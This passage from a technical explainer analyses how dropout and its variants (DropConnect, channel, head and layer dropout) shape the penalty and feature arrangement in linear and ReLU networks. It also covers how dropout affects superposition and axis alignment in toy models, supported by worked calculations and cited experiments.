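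To prevent this, Cavazza and colleagues lower the keep probability as the number of columns d grows. If θ₁ is the keep probability for a single column, their rule is θ(d) = θ₁/(d − (d − 1)θ₁). This makes λ proportional to d, which cancels the factor 1/d in the penalty. With θ₁ = 0.9, the rule keeps 47% of the columns at d = 10 but only 5% at d = 160.

They tested the adaptive rule on a 100 × 100 matrix made from ten channels plus a little noise. Dropout with a fixed keep probability of 0.9 hardly changed the small singular values that came from the noise. Dropout with the adaptive rule recovered the ten channels and closely matched the solution predicted by the squared nuclear norm.

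This is compatible with the finding by Mianjy and colleagues that dropout at any fixed rate favours solutions with few channels, because they hold the width fixed. Their threshold falls as the width grows, so a wide network can keep almost all of the target. For the target with strengths 3 and 1 at p = 0.5, the threshold is 1 with two hidden units, 0.67 with four and 0.04 with a hundred.

In wide linear networks, dropout at a fixed rate still favours sharing features across units, although it no longer removes many features. With a hundred hidden units, an exact fit to this target still incurs a dropout penalty of 10λ with one channel per unit, but only 0.16λ if the network spreads both channels evenly across all the units.

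### Evidence from film ratings

*Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control* (Arora, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from a small sample of its entries. An example is predicting how users would rate films they have not seen. The best factorization again has a penalty proportional to a squared nuclear norm divided by the width, but the norm gives more weight to rows and columns that are observed more often.

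They tested this on MovieLens, which has 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. Without dropout, wider factorizations overfitted, and the final test error rose from 0.804 at width 30 to 0.847 at width 190. The next table shows the best result among the four dropout rates they tried (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4). The last column is calculated from their results.

| Width r | Best rate tried | Test error | λ/r |
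|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.0037 |
| 70 | 0.3 | 0.776 | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.0039 |
| 150 | 0.4 | 0.772 | 0.0044 |
| 190 | 0.4 | 0.772 | 0.0035 |

The best λ was six times as large at width 190 as at width 30, but λ/r was almost the same, as expected if dropout works mainly through a penalty proportional to λ/r. The match is rough, since there were only four dropout rates and the widest factorizations might have done better with a rate above 0.4. Arora and colleagues also trained without dropout, using the test data to choose the best time to stop, and dropout still did better.

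### Deeper linear networks

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, show that with several hidden layers, the penalty has a separate term for every combination of those layers, because a mask in one layer can combine with a mask in another. For two hidden layers, there is one term for noise in the first, one for noise in the second and one for noise in both. The first two are proportional to λ and the third to λ².

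Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz and triangle inequalities to each term gives a lower limit of ν times the squared nuclear norm of the whole network's matrix. For hidden layers of widths d₁, d₂ and so on, their formula for ν simplifies to

ν = (1 + λ/d₁)(1 + λ/d₂)... − 1

With one hidden layer, ν equals λ/r. In narrow networks, ν grows quickly with depth. At p = 0.5, it is 0.2 for one hidden layer of width 5 and 1.49 for five such layers.

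A deep network reaches this limit only if it meets a stricter version of equalization, in which all terms of the same kind are equal for every combination of layers and units. Every matrix has an equalized arrangement in a network with one hidden layer, but Mianjy and Arora could prove this for deeper networks only when the matrix has a single channel. Their full description of the optimum therefore covers only targets whose strongest channel exceeds the second by at least 1/ν times the strength of the second, in which case dropout removes every channel but the strongest.

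Networks with one output always satisfy this condition, because they have only one channel. One optimal arrangement gives every unit in a hidden layer the same incoming weights, so they all carry the same feature. Mianjy and Arora trained a single-output network with five hidden layers of width 5, and it quickly became almost equalized and stayed that way.

In experiments on deep networks with several outputs, higher dropout rates left fewer channels, as expected. But dropout reduced the strengths of the remaining channels by unequal amounts, whereas a squared nuclear norm penalty would have reduced them by equal amounts. So the simple shrinkage rule for one hidden layer does not fully apply to deeper networks.

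### Networks with activation functions

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Arora and colleagues derive the penalty

λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖² × (average of aᵢ²)

where aᵢ is unit i's activation after the ReLU. This formula is exact for squared error and makes no assumption about the inputs. If the inputs are whitened and symmetric around zero, each ReLU is off half the time, and the penalty is half of that for a linear network with the same weights.

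The proof of equalization fails for ReLU networks because it relies on rotating the hidden layer without changing the output, and a ReLU prevents most rotations. We can still replace one ReLU unit with two that each have the same incoming weights and half the outgoing weights. This leaves the output unchanged, and the two units together have half the original unit's penalty. A ReLU network with spare units can therefore reduce the penalty by duplicating others. Without spare units, balancing may require changing what the network computes, and no theorem guarantees that the best ReLU network is equalized.

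Arora and colleagues measured the balance in networks trained to distinguish handwritten 4s from 7s. They defined a unit's flow as the size of its outgoing weight times its typical activation, and calculated an index that equals 1 when all flows are the same. They tested dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and higher rates gave more equal flows at every width. A given rate had less effect in wider networks. Plain gradient descent also produced fairly balanced networks, so dropout is not the only cause of balance.

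They describe this as a reduction in co-adaptation, which they use to mean that a few units dominate the output. The term originally meant that a unit is useful only when particular others are present. The 45-degree arrangement for strengths 3 and 1 is perfectly balanced, but each unit depends on the other to cancel its crosstalk, so equal flows do not prove that units work independently.

Mori and Mignacco found a related effect in networks with a smooth, S-shaped activation function. They trained a student network to imitate a fixed teacher network with the same number of hidden units, and held the student's outgoing weights fixed. Early in training, each student unit resembles all teacher units equally. Without dropout, this state is unstable, and each student unit eventually aligns mainly with one teacher unit. If the keep probability is below a critical value, this state becomes stable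 and the units never specialize.

Unlike in a linear network, mixing is a disadvantage here because the student needs specialized units to copy the teacher exactly. Dropout can still be worthwhile when the labels are very noisy. In one case with two student units and one teacher unit, a keep probability of 0.7 left both student units sharing the feature and gave smaller errors than a keep probability of 0.96, which led to specialization.

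### Which assumptions fail in practice

Real inputs are rarely whitened, but the equalization argument for one hidden layer still holds without whitening. If the inputs are correlated or differ in size, the average squared activation replaces ‖vᵢ‖² in the penalty. Dropout then balances the product of each unit's outgoing norm and its typical activation. Weights along input directions in which the data barely vary can be very large while adding almost nothing to the penalty. Arora and colleagues call whitening a strong assumption because they are concerned with whether dropout limits the complexity of what a network can learn. They point out that, with whitened inputs, dropout only scales down the solution of a deep linear network with one output.

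Squared error is a more serious restriction, because classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. With cross-entropy, the penalty has no simple closed form, and the approximation by Wager and colleagues gives more weight to examples on which the model is unsure. Two units with equal norms can therefore contribute unequally to the penalty if one is active mostly on examples where the model is confident.

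The theory also describes the minimum of an average over all masks, while training takes a limited number of steps with one random mask at a time. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) examines these steps in very wide networks where each of n units contributes about 1/n of the output from the start. The features are therefore already spread out, and the penalty is of order λ/n. In the limit of infinite width, the penalty influences training only if the keep probability θ falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does in the adaptive rule of Cavazza and colleagues. But dropout multiplies the updates of active units by 1/θ, so the learning rate must then be of order 1/n or smaller, which makes training impractically slow.

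At an ordinary keep probability and learning rate, dropout in this limit updates a random subset of the units at each step, using a larger step size and a gradient computed from the full network. Averaged over the masks, this update is the same as an ordinary gradient step, so it has no direct tendency to equalize the units.

Chizat and colleagues separated these effects in a ReLU network with 4,000 hidden units, which they trained with a cross-entropy loss to distinguish two handwritten digits. Applying the masks only to the updates gave almost the full benefit of dropout. Also masking the output computation, with independent masks, did not help and sometimes reduced performance. Standard dropout uses the same mask for both, which creates the penalty, and it performed slightly better than masking the updates alone. The penalty therefore still had an effect at this width, but it accounted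 for only a small part of dropout's benefit.

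## Which axes each form of dropout singles out

Standard dropout draws a separate mask entry for every unit. Other forms mask individual weights, or share one entry across many units so that a whole feature map, attention head, token vector or layer is dropped at once. These masks can single out different axes, or none.

The two-layer linear network UVᵀx, with whitened inputs and squared error, is convenient for comparing these forms of dropout. The test case is again the target with strengths 3 and 1, whose two singular channels serve as features.

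### How the mask determines the penalty

Let mᵢ be the random number by which dropout multiplies unit i, scaled so that its average is 1, and let cᵢⱼ be the covariance of mᵢ and mⱼ. The noise on units i and j then has covariance cᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ. Pal, Lane and colleagues (2019), in *On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout*, worked out what such noise adds to the expected squared error for any pattern of covariances. With whitened inputs, the penalty is

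Σ cᵢⱼ (uᵢ·uⱼ)(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of units, including i = j. If every unit has its own mask entry, cᵢⱼ is λ for i = j and zero otherwise, which gives the familiar λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖². If two units share a mask entry, their cᵢⱼ is also λ, and the penalty gains cross terms that depend on how similar their weights are.

The formula also applies to the last hidden layer of a deep nonlinear network, as long as the readout is linear and the loss is squared error. The average of hᵢhⱼ over the data then replaces vᵢ·vⱼ.

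### Gaussian multipliers

Srivastava and colleagues also tried multiplying each activation by a Gaussian random number with mean 1 and variance λ. The noise on unit i has variance λhᵢ², as it does with on-off masks, and is independent across units. The penalty is therefore the same, and the only rotations that never change it are still those that do nothing but swap units or reverse their signs.

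The match extends to linear networks of any depth. Their output is linear in each multiplier, so the expected squared error depends only on the multipliers' means and variances. Dropout can therefore single out the units without switching them off completely.

In nonlinear networks, the two kinds of noise had similar benefits. On handwritten digits, the error rate was 1.08% with on-off masks and 0.95% with Gaussian multipliers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the rates were 12.6% and 12.5%. Srivastava and colleagues averaged these results over ten runs and considered them preliminary.

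### Masks on weights

DropConnect (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013, *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*) gives each weight its own mask entry. Standard dropout can be seen as a restricted version in which all of a unit's outgoing weights share one entry.

When DropConnect acts on the hidden layer's outgoing weights, the activations stay exact, but output j receives noise with variance λ Σ uⱼᵢ²hᵢ², where uⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to output j. Summing this variance over the outputs gives λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²hᵢ², the same penalty as for standard dropout. This holds for any inputs, and for nonlinear hidden layers too.

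If DropConnect acts on the incoming weights instead, unit i receives noise with variance λ Σ vₖᵢ²xₖ², where vₖᵢ is the weight from input k. With whitened inputs, this variance averages to λ‖vᵢ‖², and the penalty is again λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖². So masking the weights on either side of the hidden layer singles out the hidden units, just as masking the units does.

Masking both sides at once produces stronger noise of the same form. *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (Senen-Cerda and Sanders, 2020) shows that λ becomes (1 − θ²)/θ², where θ is the chance of keeping a weight. This is the dropout strength for a keep probability of θ², because a path through a hidden unit survives only if both its weights do. Dropping half the weights in each layer therefore has the same penalty as dropping three quarters of the units. With this masking, the best network in the test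 case with two hidden units keeps only the stronger feature, at a strength of 1.2, compared with 2 when half the units are dropped.

Senen-Cerda and Sanders also analyse how quickly training approaches the best arrangements. If a network with one output starts close to an optimum and is trained with very small steps, its distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially. The rate is roughly inversely proportional to the width, so wide networks converge slowly under both standard dropout and DropConnect. With 100 hidden units and θ = 0.5, their formulas give DropConnect on both layers a rate about 1.5 times that of standard dropout. The two methods can thus favour the same kind of arrangement but reach it at different speeds.

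### Correlated inputs

The match between standard dropout and DropConnect on incoming weights breaks down when inputs are correlated. Take two inputs that always have the same value x, with an average square of 1, and a hidden unit that reads them:

| Incoming weights | Activation | Noise variance, standard dropout | Noise variance, DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2x | 4λ | 4λ |
| (1, 1) | 2x | 4λ | 2λ |
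| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2λ |

The effect of standard dropout depends only on the unit's activation, so it is the same for the first two rows. DropConnect favours reading the same information from both inputs, because their errors partly cancel. It also penalizes the third unit, which contributes nothing to the output when there is no noise.

In this case DropConnect singles out the input axes as well as the hidden units. If the inputs are the activations of an earlier layer, masks on one weight matrix can affect how features align with the axes of the layers on both sides of it. Uncorrelated inputs that differ only in size cause no mismatch between the two penalties.

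Pal and colleagues state that DropConnect is equivalent to standard dropout for any inputs, but their proof leaves out the cross terms between inputs, which vanish only when the inputs are uncorrelated. Their simulation confirmed the equivalence only for independent Gaussian inputs, for which the cross terms are close to zero. For standard dropout, Mianjy and Arora handle correlated inputs by absorbing the correlations into the first weight matrix. That does not work for DropConnect on incoming weights, because its masks act on the individual entries of that matrix.

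### Feature maps

Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, tested two forms of dropout in a network that locates human joints in photographs. Masking each position in a feature map separately lengthened training but did not prevent overfitting. Keeping or dropping each feature map as a whole, a method they called SpatialDropout, improved performance, especially on a dataset with only 3,987 training images.

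Suppose a later layer averages a feature map over 100 positions, each with an activation of 1. The average has a noise variance of λ/100 if each position has its own mask entry, because the errors largely cancel, and λ if all the positions share one entry. Both kinds of mask single out feature maps rather than mixtures of them, but the noise from separate entries mostly disappears when later layers pool positions.

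Tompson and colleagues placed the masks before a 1 × 1 convolution, which reads one position at a time. For such a layer with squared error, both kinds of mask have the same penalty, because both are equally likely to drop a given feature map at a given position. Tompson and colleagues instead base their explanation on a filter's weight update, which adds up contributions from all positions. Neighbouring positions make similar contributions, so if a mask removes one, its neighbour supplies nearly the same update, and the main effect is to lower the learning rate.

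This method, also called channel dropout, gives researchers a reason to treat a feature map as one unit when they study or ablate it, but it doesn't guarantee that the map represents one feature. *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that a feature map corresponds to one feature in principle, but that a filter may detect different features at different places in the image. This can happen because most architectures shrink their feature maps by skipping positions, so shifting the image does not simply shift the output.

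### Attention heads and blocks of units

When a group of units shares a mask entry, the noise within the group has covariance λh_g h_gᵀ, where h_g holds the group's activations. All its units rise or fall together, and the penalty becomes

λ Σ ‖U_g V_gᵀ‖²

where U_g and V_g contain the weights of group g and the sum runs over the groups. Rotating a group by Q turns U_g V_gᵀ into U_g QQᵀV_gᵀ, which is the same matrix. The penalty therefore depends on what each group computes but not on how the group arranges it internally.

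Consider four hidden units in two groups of two. If both features of the test case are in the same group, a 45-degree rotation leaves the penalty at 10λ. If each group holds one feature, a 45-degree rotation across the groups lowers the penalty from 10λ to 8λ. The best exact fit has a penalty of 5λ, with each group computing both features at half strength. Dropping groups thus favours storing the same information in several groups, but does not favour copying it within a group.

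The number of units dropped together also affects which features survive. With four hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the best network under standard dropout represents the two features at strengths of 2.33 and 0.33. If the units drop in pairs, the best strengths are 2 and 0.67. Pal and colleagues describe this change for blocks of any size, assuming that the keep probability falls as the network gets wider. With single units, every feature loses the same amount of strength. With larger blocks, the strongest features shrink by the same factor, while the weaker ones still lose the same amount and may disappear. Once the blocks are large enough, all features shrink by the same factor.

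They intended this analysis to explain DropBlock, which drops neighbouring activations in a convolutional network, but simplified the method by using fixed blocks that don't overlap. To test the theory in a deep network, they gave the image classifier ResNet-50 a final hidden layer of 80 units and dropped those units in blocks of five. On small datasets of digits and photographs, the loss came close to the predicted minimum, and the singular values of the network's outputs matched the theory except for the smallest one. These results support the formula for a nonlinear network with a linear readout, but they don't show how the features were arranged within the blocks.

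The group penalty also applies to attention heads. A head takes a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, and an output matrix maps the result into the residual stream. For fixed attention weights, rotating these vectors has no effect if the output matrix is rotated to match. Dropping whole heads therefore singles out heads, but not any coordinate within a head or the residual stream. This gives researchers a reason to examine a head as a whole, but not to expect it to be the only place where the network stores a feature.

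Dropout in the original transformer, by contrast, singles out the coordinates of the residual stream and leaves every head partly active. A ReLU layer already privileges single units, and dropping blocks of them adds no further preference for how features are arranged within a block.

### Whole tokens and whole layers

If all units share one mask entry, the noise covariance is λhhᵀ and the penalty is λ‖UVᵀ‖². The penalty depends only on the matrix that the network computes, so rotating the hidden layer doesn't change it. In the test case, the penalty is 10λ for every arrangement that fits the target exactly. The best solution multiplies all strengths by the keep probability, as in standard dropout with one feature per unit, so neither feature disappears, however high the dropout rate is.

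Dropping whole token vectors from a language model's input encourages the model to recover information from other tokens, but doesn't single out any direction within a token's vector. Dropout on attention weights doesn't either, since removing a link blocks the whole vector that would have passed along it.

Skipping a whole layer removes only what the layer would have added to each token's vector in the residual stream. The noise lies along the layer's output vector, which can point in any direction, so it has no preferred axes. As with groups, two layers that contribute separately to the stream can each carry half of a feature, which reduces the damage from losing one. Training with skipped layers could therefore make a model less dependent on any one layer without making its neurons easier to interpret.

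### The forms compared

The next table is for whitened inputs and squared error. The fourth column gives the penalty for an exact fit to the target with strengths 3 and 1, first with the features on separate units and then after rotating those two units by 45 degrees.

| What each mask entry covers | Noise covariance | Penalty | Separate, rotated | Rotations that never change the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
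| One unit, on or off | λ·diag(hᵢ²) | λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² | 10λ, 8λ | Swaps and sign changes of units |
| One unit, Gaussian multiplier | λ·diag(hᵢ²) | λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² | 10λ, 8λ | Swaps and sign changes of units |
| One incoming weight | λ·diag(Σ vₖᵢ²xₖ²) | λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² | 10λ, 8λ | Swaps and sign changes of units |
| One outgoing weight | λ·diag(Σ uⱼᵢ²hᵢ²), in the outputs | λ Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² | 10λ, 8λ | Swaps and sign changes of units |
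| One weight, in both layers | Noise in both the hidden layer and the outputs | λ(2 + λ) Σ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖² | 10λ(2 + λ), 8λ(2 + λ) | Swaps and sign changes of units |
| A feature map, head or block | λh_g h_gᵀ within each group | λ Σ ‖U_g V_gᵀ‖² | 10λ, 10λ in one group; 10λ, 8λ across groups | Any rotation within a group; swaps of groups of equal size |
| A whole token vector or layer | λhhᵀ | λ‖UVᵀ‖² | 10λ, 10λ | All |

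### Where equal penalties hide differences

Forms of dropout with the same penalty in a linear network can behave differently once the network has activation functions. Suppose a ReLU unit reads two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights 1 and −2. Their weighted sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0. Standard dropout on this unit leaves its output at 0. In a quarter of training steps, DropConnect at p = 0.5 removes the negative weight and doubles the positive one, so the unit outputs 2. DropConnect therefore raises the unit's average output from 0 to 0.5 as well as adding noise.

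Wan and colleagues took account of this at test time. Instead of using the average weights, they approximated the distribution of each unit's input by a Gaussian, drew 1,000 samples and averaged the resulting activations. They compared the methods on handwritten digits, using networks with two layers of 800 units:

| Activation function | Error without dropout | Standard dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
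| ReLU | 1.62% | 1.28% | 1.20% |
| Sigmoid (S-shaped, from 0 to 1) | 1.78% | 1.38% | 1.55% |
| Tanh (S-shaped, from −1 to 1) | 1.65% | 1.58% | 1.36% |

The better method depended on the activation function, so the two are not interchangeable in nonlinear networks. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the masks, because the methods also differed in their test procedure.

The loss also affects which units each form of dropout penalizes. For example, a hidden unit in a two-class classifier might have an activation of 1 and add 1 to the score of each class. At p = 0.5, standard dropout changes both scores together, to 0 or to 2, so the predicted probabilities stay at 50% each. DropConnect on the outgoing weights can change one score without the other. Half the time, one score is 2 and the other is 0, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. With squared error on the scores, both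 methods add a penalty of 2λ for this unit, but with cross-entropy only DropConnect penalizes it.

The penalty also leaves out the noise in the weight updates. The average loss is the same whether each training example has its own mask or a batch of examples shares one, but Wan and colleagues found that a single mask for a batch of 128 images did not regularize the network enough.

These differences affect how to interpret ablation. Standard dropout at a rate of 0.1 sets each unit to zero in a tenth of training steps. The matching Gaussian multiplier has a standard deviation of 0.33 and falls to zero or below in only about 0.1% of steps. With DropConnect at p = 0.5, a unit with 100 outgoing weights practically never loses all of them at once. Setting one unit to zero therefore recreates a condition that is common in training with standard dropout, rare with Gaussian dropout, and almost never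 seen with DropConnect.

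## Feature alignment and superposition in toy models with dropout

In a linear network, storing more features than there are hidden units never reduces the error. Elhage and colleagues obtained superposition by adding a ReLU to the output of an otherwise linear network. Nothing in this small model distinguishes the unit axes from other directions, so it is useful for studying the effects of dropout. Two experiments posted on online forums added dropout to the model's hidden layer and examined the directions of the features and how many the network stored.

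### The ReLU-output model

The model compresses a list x of n feature values into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the hidden space. The same matrix encodes and decodes, so the model reads feature i by taking the dot product of h and Wᵢ. The bias b has one entry per feature. A positive entry lets the model output the average value of a feature it does not store, and a negative entry cancels small false readings.

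Elhage and colleagues trained the model on artificial data. Each feature is present with probability q, independently of the others. Its value is 0 when it is absent and a random number between 0 and 1 when it is present. Features are sparse if q is small and dense if q is close to 1. The loss is the squared error weighted by each feature's importance.

The ReLU lets two features share one unit. Suppose feature A has the weight 1 and feature B the weight −1 (an antipodal pair). If only A is present, at 0.8, the unit's activation is 0.8. The readings are 0.8 for A and −0.8 for B, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are correct. If A is at 0.8 and B at 0.5, the activation is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. With q = 0.05, exactly one of the two features is present in 9.5% of inputs, and both are present in only 0.25%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in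 their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the features become sparser, the ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Without dropout, the toy model from the first section is rotation-invariant because its output depends on W only through WᵀW. With dropout, it depends on WᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of rescaled mask entries. Rotating W by O changes the product to WᵀOᵀDOW. For most rotations OᵀDO is no longer diagonal, so the average loss may depend on how the features are oriented.

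In *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda asked whether dropout would create a privileged basis in this model, whether the geometric arrangements would survive, and whether features would be more or less aligned with the units. Nanda had earlier tried a version with the ReLU on the hidden layer instead of the output. It learned a large positive bias that kept every hidden ReLU on, which made the layer linear again.

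### Measuring dimensions per feature

A feature's direction has a length of about 1 if the model stores the feature fully and about 0 if the model ignores it. The sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖², is therefore roughly the number of stored features, and Elhage and colleagues call m/‖W‖² the number of dimensions per feature. With two hidden units (m = 2), this ratio is 1 for two features at right angles, 0.5 for two antipodal pairs and 0.4 for five features of length 1 in a pentagon.

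*Toy Models of Superposition* describes models trained with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units at many levels of sparsity. The number of dimensions per feature fell as features became rarer, but it stayed near 1 and then near 0.5 over wide ranges of sparsity. At 0.5, the features formed antipodal pairs.

A second measure is each feature's share of a dimension. For feature i, this is the squared length of Wᵢ divided by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including feature i, onto the direction of Wᵢ. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a share of ½, and each feature in a pentagon has a share of ⅖. Shrinking all feature vectors by the same factor leaves this measure unchanged but raises m/‖W‖², which affects comparisons between models with and without dropout.

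### Orientation in two hidden dimensions

The first forum experiment addressed Nanda's question using equally important features. The experimenter trained many models with two hidden units and recorded the direction of the longest feature in each. Since all the features were alike, choosing the longest was close to choosing at random, except that it guaranteed the model had stored the feature.

Without dropout, these directions were spread uniformly around the circle. With dropout and features present 20% of the time, the directions avoided the unit axes at low dropout rates and lined up with them at rates above about 50%. Models with more hidden units also showed alignment at high dropout rates when features were sparse, both in the recorded directions and in the weights. A reader of the post added that the kurtosis of the activations rose with the dropout rate, which is further evidence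 of a privileged basis.

This experiment shows that dropout alone can privilege the units, and that the preferred orientation can reverse as the dropout rate changes. A single comparison of models trained with and without dropout may therefore find either orientation, depending on the rate used.

With dense features, the effect disappeared or became much weaker, and the experimenter had no explanation. A possible explanation comes from the linear theory. When all features are always present, the model stores only as many directions as it has units. If these directions are equally strong and at right angles, every unit has the same total squared readout weight. The dropout penalty is then proportional to the average squared length of h, which rotations do not change. A preference for one rotation over another could come only from the output ReLU, which has little effect if few outputs would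 otherwise be negative.

### Superposition under dropout

Edoardo Pona, in *Superposition and Dropout*, used the same model and data, mostly with a dropout rate of 0.4. In models with five features of different importance and two hidden units, increasing the sparsity changed the arrangement as follows:

| | Without dropout | With dropout at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense features | The two most important features at right angles | Not described for this model |
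| Sparser features | More features, in superposition | More features, in superposition |
| Sparsest features | All five features in a regular pentagon | Antipodal pairs, never all five features |
| Orientation | Arbitrary | Along the unit axes |

The alignment at a dropout rate of 0.4 does not match the first experiment, where features aligned only above about 0.5. Pona's features differed in importance, while those in the other experiment were equally important, and the sparsity levels may also have differed. Neither experiment varied these settings separately, so the dropout rate at which alignment begins is uncertain.

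Pona also trained models with 20 features and five hidden units, and plotted the length of each feature's direction and how much it overlapped with other features. When features were sparse, models with dropout had less superposition than models without it. As sparsity increased, their features also moved from separate to shared dimensions more gradually. In the first experiment, the number of dimensions per feature also generally rose with the dropout rate, but a little dropout reduced it at some sparsity levels.

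The dimensions-per-feature curves are weaker evidence than the plots of individual features because shrinking the feature vectors also raises the curves. With the usual rescaling by 1/θ, the average error in reproducing a feature that occurs alone is smallest when the feature's squared length is θ, as the four-feature example below confirms. At p = 0.4, two antipodal pairs then have ‖W‖² = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so m/‖W‖² is 0.83 instead of 0.5. The number of dimensions per feature seems to rise by two thirds, even though the model still stores four features in two dimensions. Shrinkage cannot turn a pentagon into antipodal pairs, so that change means the model stores a different number of features.

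### The cost in accuracy

Dropout at 0.4 reduced the model's accuracy. At 0.15, accuracy and the amount of superposition were both between their values without dropout and at 0.4. Even with more computation, the dropout models did not catch up, so dropout did more than slow down training.

Worse performance alone does not explain why the dropout model had less superposition. A poorly trained model may not yet represent its less important features, which would also reduce superposition, so Pona compared the dropout model with one trained without dropout only until it reached the same performance. The model trained without dropout still had much more superposition.

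Part of the reconstruction error comes from the feature length that is best under dropout. If the squared length is θ = 0.6, the network with all units on returns only 0.6 for a feature whose value is 1. The feature is still easy to identify, but its output is too small. Shi and colleagues define superposition as requiring that feature directions overlap and that a given kind of decoder can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Under that definition, a full comparison would also report how well each model's features can be recovered, perhaps after correcting for uniform shrinkage.

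### Extra overlap with dense features

When features were dense and their importance declined exponentially, Pona found that dropout increased superposition instead of reducing it. The model without dropout stored only the five most important features. With dropout, it also weakly represented some less important features, which created overlap. This happened even in a model without the output ReLU. When all features were equally important, dropout only ever reduced superposition.

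Pona tentatively suggests that because dropout damages the stored copy of even the most important feature but never masks the bias, the model relies more on the bias and gives that feature a shorter direction. Shorter directions interfere less with one another, so adding a weak extra feature would do less harm.

This explains why the extra overlap does little harm, but not why it helps the model. It may help because dropout noise grows with the average squared activation, which includes the square of the mean. Feature values between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 when the features are always present. A unit that stores only one feature with a weight of 1 has an average squared activation of 1/3, so its noise variance is λ/3.

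If the unit also subtracts 1/15 of each of the 15 features that the model would otherwise ignore, its mean activation falls to 0 and its average squared activation to 0.089, so the noise variance is only 0.089λ. The 15 extra features add only 0.006 to the error on the important feature, and the bias restores the missing mean. At p = 0.4, the total error on the important feature falls from 0.22 to 0.065. Errors on the other 15 features hardly matter because those features have low importance.

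This could also explain the difference between equal and unequal importance. Elhage and colleagues note that the model without dropout already stores arbitrary mixtures of features when the features are dense and equally important. Any further mixing would be hard to see in that case. Centring the feature values on zero would test this explanation, because the mean activation would then be zero from the start and this reason for adding weak features would disappear.

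### Does spreading a feature make it more fragile?

Pona proposed that, for sparse features, dropout discourages superposition because a feature in superposition usually involves several units. Dropout disturbs a feature more often when it uses more units. The probability that all n of a feature's units stay on is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. At p = 0.4, that is 60% for one unit, 36% for two and 8% for five.

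The calculation is correct, but it treats every disturbance as equally bad. If a feature is spread evenly over five units, losing one removes only a fifth of it, and at a dropout rate of p = 0.4 the chance of losing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. By the λ/r result for linear networks, spreading a feature of strength 1 over five units instead of one reduces the variance of its reading from 0.67 to 0.13 at the same dropout rate.

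The toy models minimize squared error, so the size of a disturbance matters, whereas the number of disturbances would matter if any disturbance made a feature useless. Superposition also doesn't require features to use several units. In an aligned antipodal pair, two features share one unit, and each stays intact with probability 1 − p, the same as if it had the unit to itself.

When dropout removes one of a feature's units in a narrow hidden layer, the remaining activation may point partly towards another feature and produce a false reading. The λ/r result does not account for this effect. Whether spreading a feature across units helps depends on how these false readings compare with the reduced noise on the feature itself.

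### Four features on two units

Suppose four equally important features form two antipodal pairs in two hidden units. Each pair has its own unit in the aligned layout, while the pairs lie along the two diagonals in the rotated layout. Each feature's direction has squared length θ, dropout multiplies surviving activations by 1/θ, and all biases are zero. One feature is present, with value 1, and in the aligned layout it is on unit 1.

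| Units left on | Probability | Squared error, aligned | Squared error, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 only | p(1 − p) | 0 | ½ |
| Unit 2 only | p(1 − p) | 1 | ½ |
| Neither | p² | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | p | p |

In the rotated layout, losing one unit reduces the correct output from 1 to ½ and raises one of the other pair's outputs from 0 to ½. Each change contributes ¼ to the error. Dropout therefore disturbs the rotated feature more often but usually by less, and the average error is the same in both layouts. This holds for any squared length s, since both layouts have an average error of 1 − 2s + s²/θ, which is lowest at s = θ.

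A small positive bias β on every output breaks the tie. In the aligned layout, a feature's output is too low by 1 whenever dropout removes its unit, and the bias then reduces the squared error by about 2β. This happens with probability p, so the average reduction is about 2pβ.

In the rotated layout, losing one unit leaves one output too low by ½ and another too high by ½. The bias helps the first and harms the second by the same amount, apart from terms in β². It brings a saving only when dropout removes both units, so the average saving is about 2p²β. For β below ½, the full expressions are

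aligned: p − 2pβ + (3 + p)β²

rotated: p − 2p²β + (3 − 2p + 3p²)β²

At p = 0.5, the best bias reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.43 in the aligned layout and to 0.48 in the rotated one. At p = 0.1, the errors are almost the same, at 0.097 and 0.100.

These figures assume that every input contains one feature. On an empty input, the bias produces four false outputs, for a loss of 4β² in either layout. With four features at q = 0.2, empty inputs are as common as inputs with exactly one feature. Including both kinds halves the gap between the layouts at p = 0.5, but the aligned layout still does better.

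The calculation suggests why features might align with the units at high dropout rates. Alignment concentrates the damage from dropout, and a constant bias can partly correct the error left by a completely missing feature. But alignment is better here at every dropout rate, so the calculation does not explain why features avoided the axes at low rates in the first experiment.

### Two features at once

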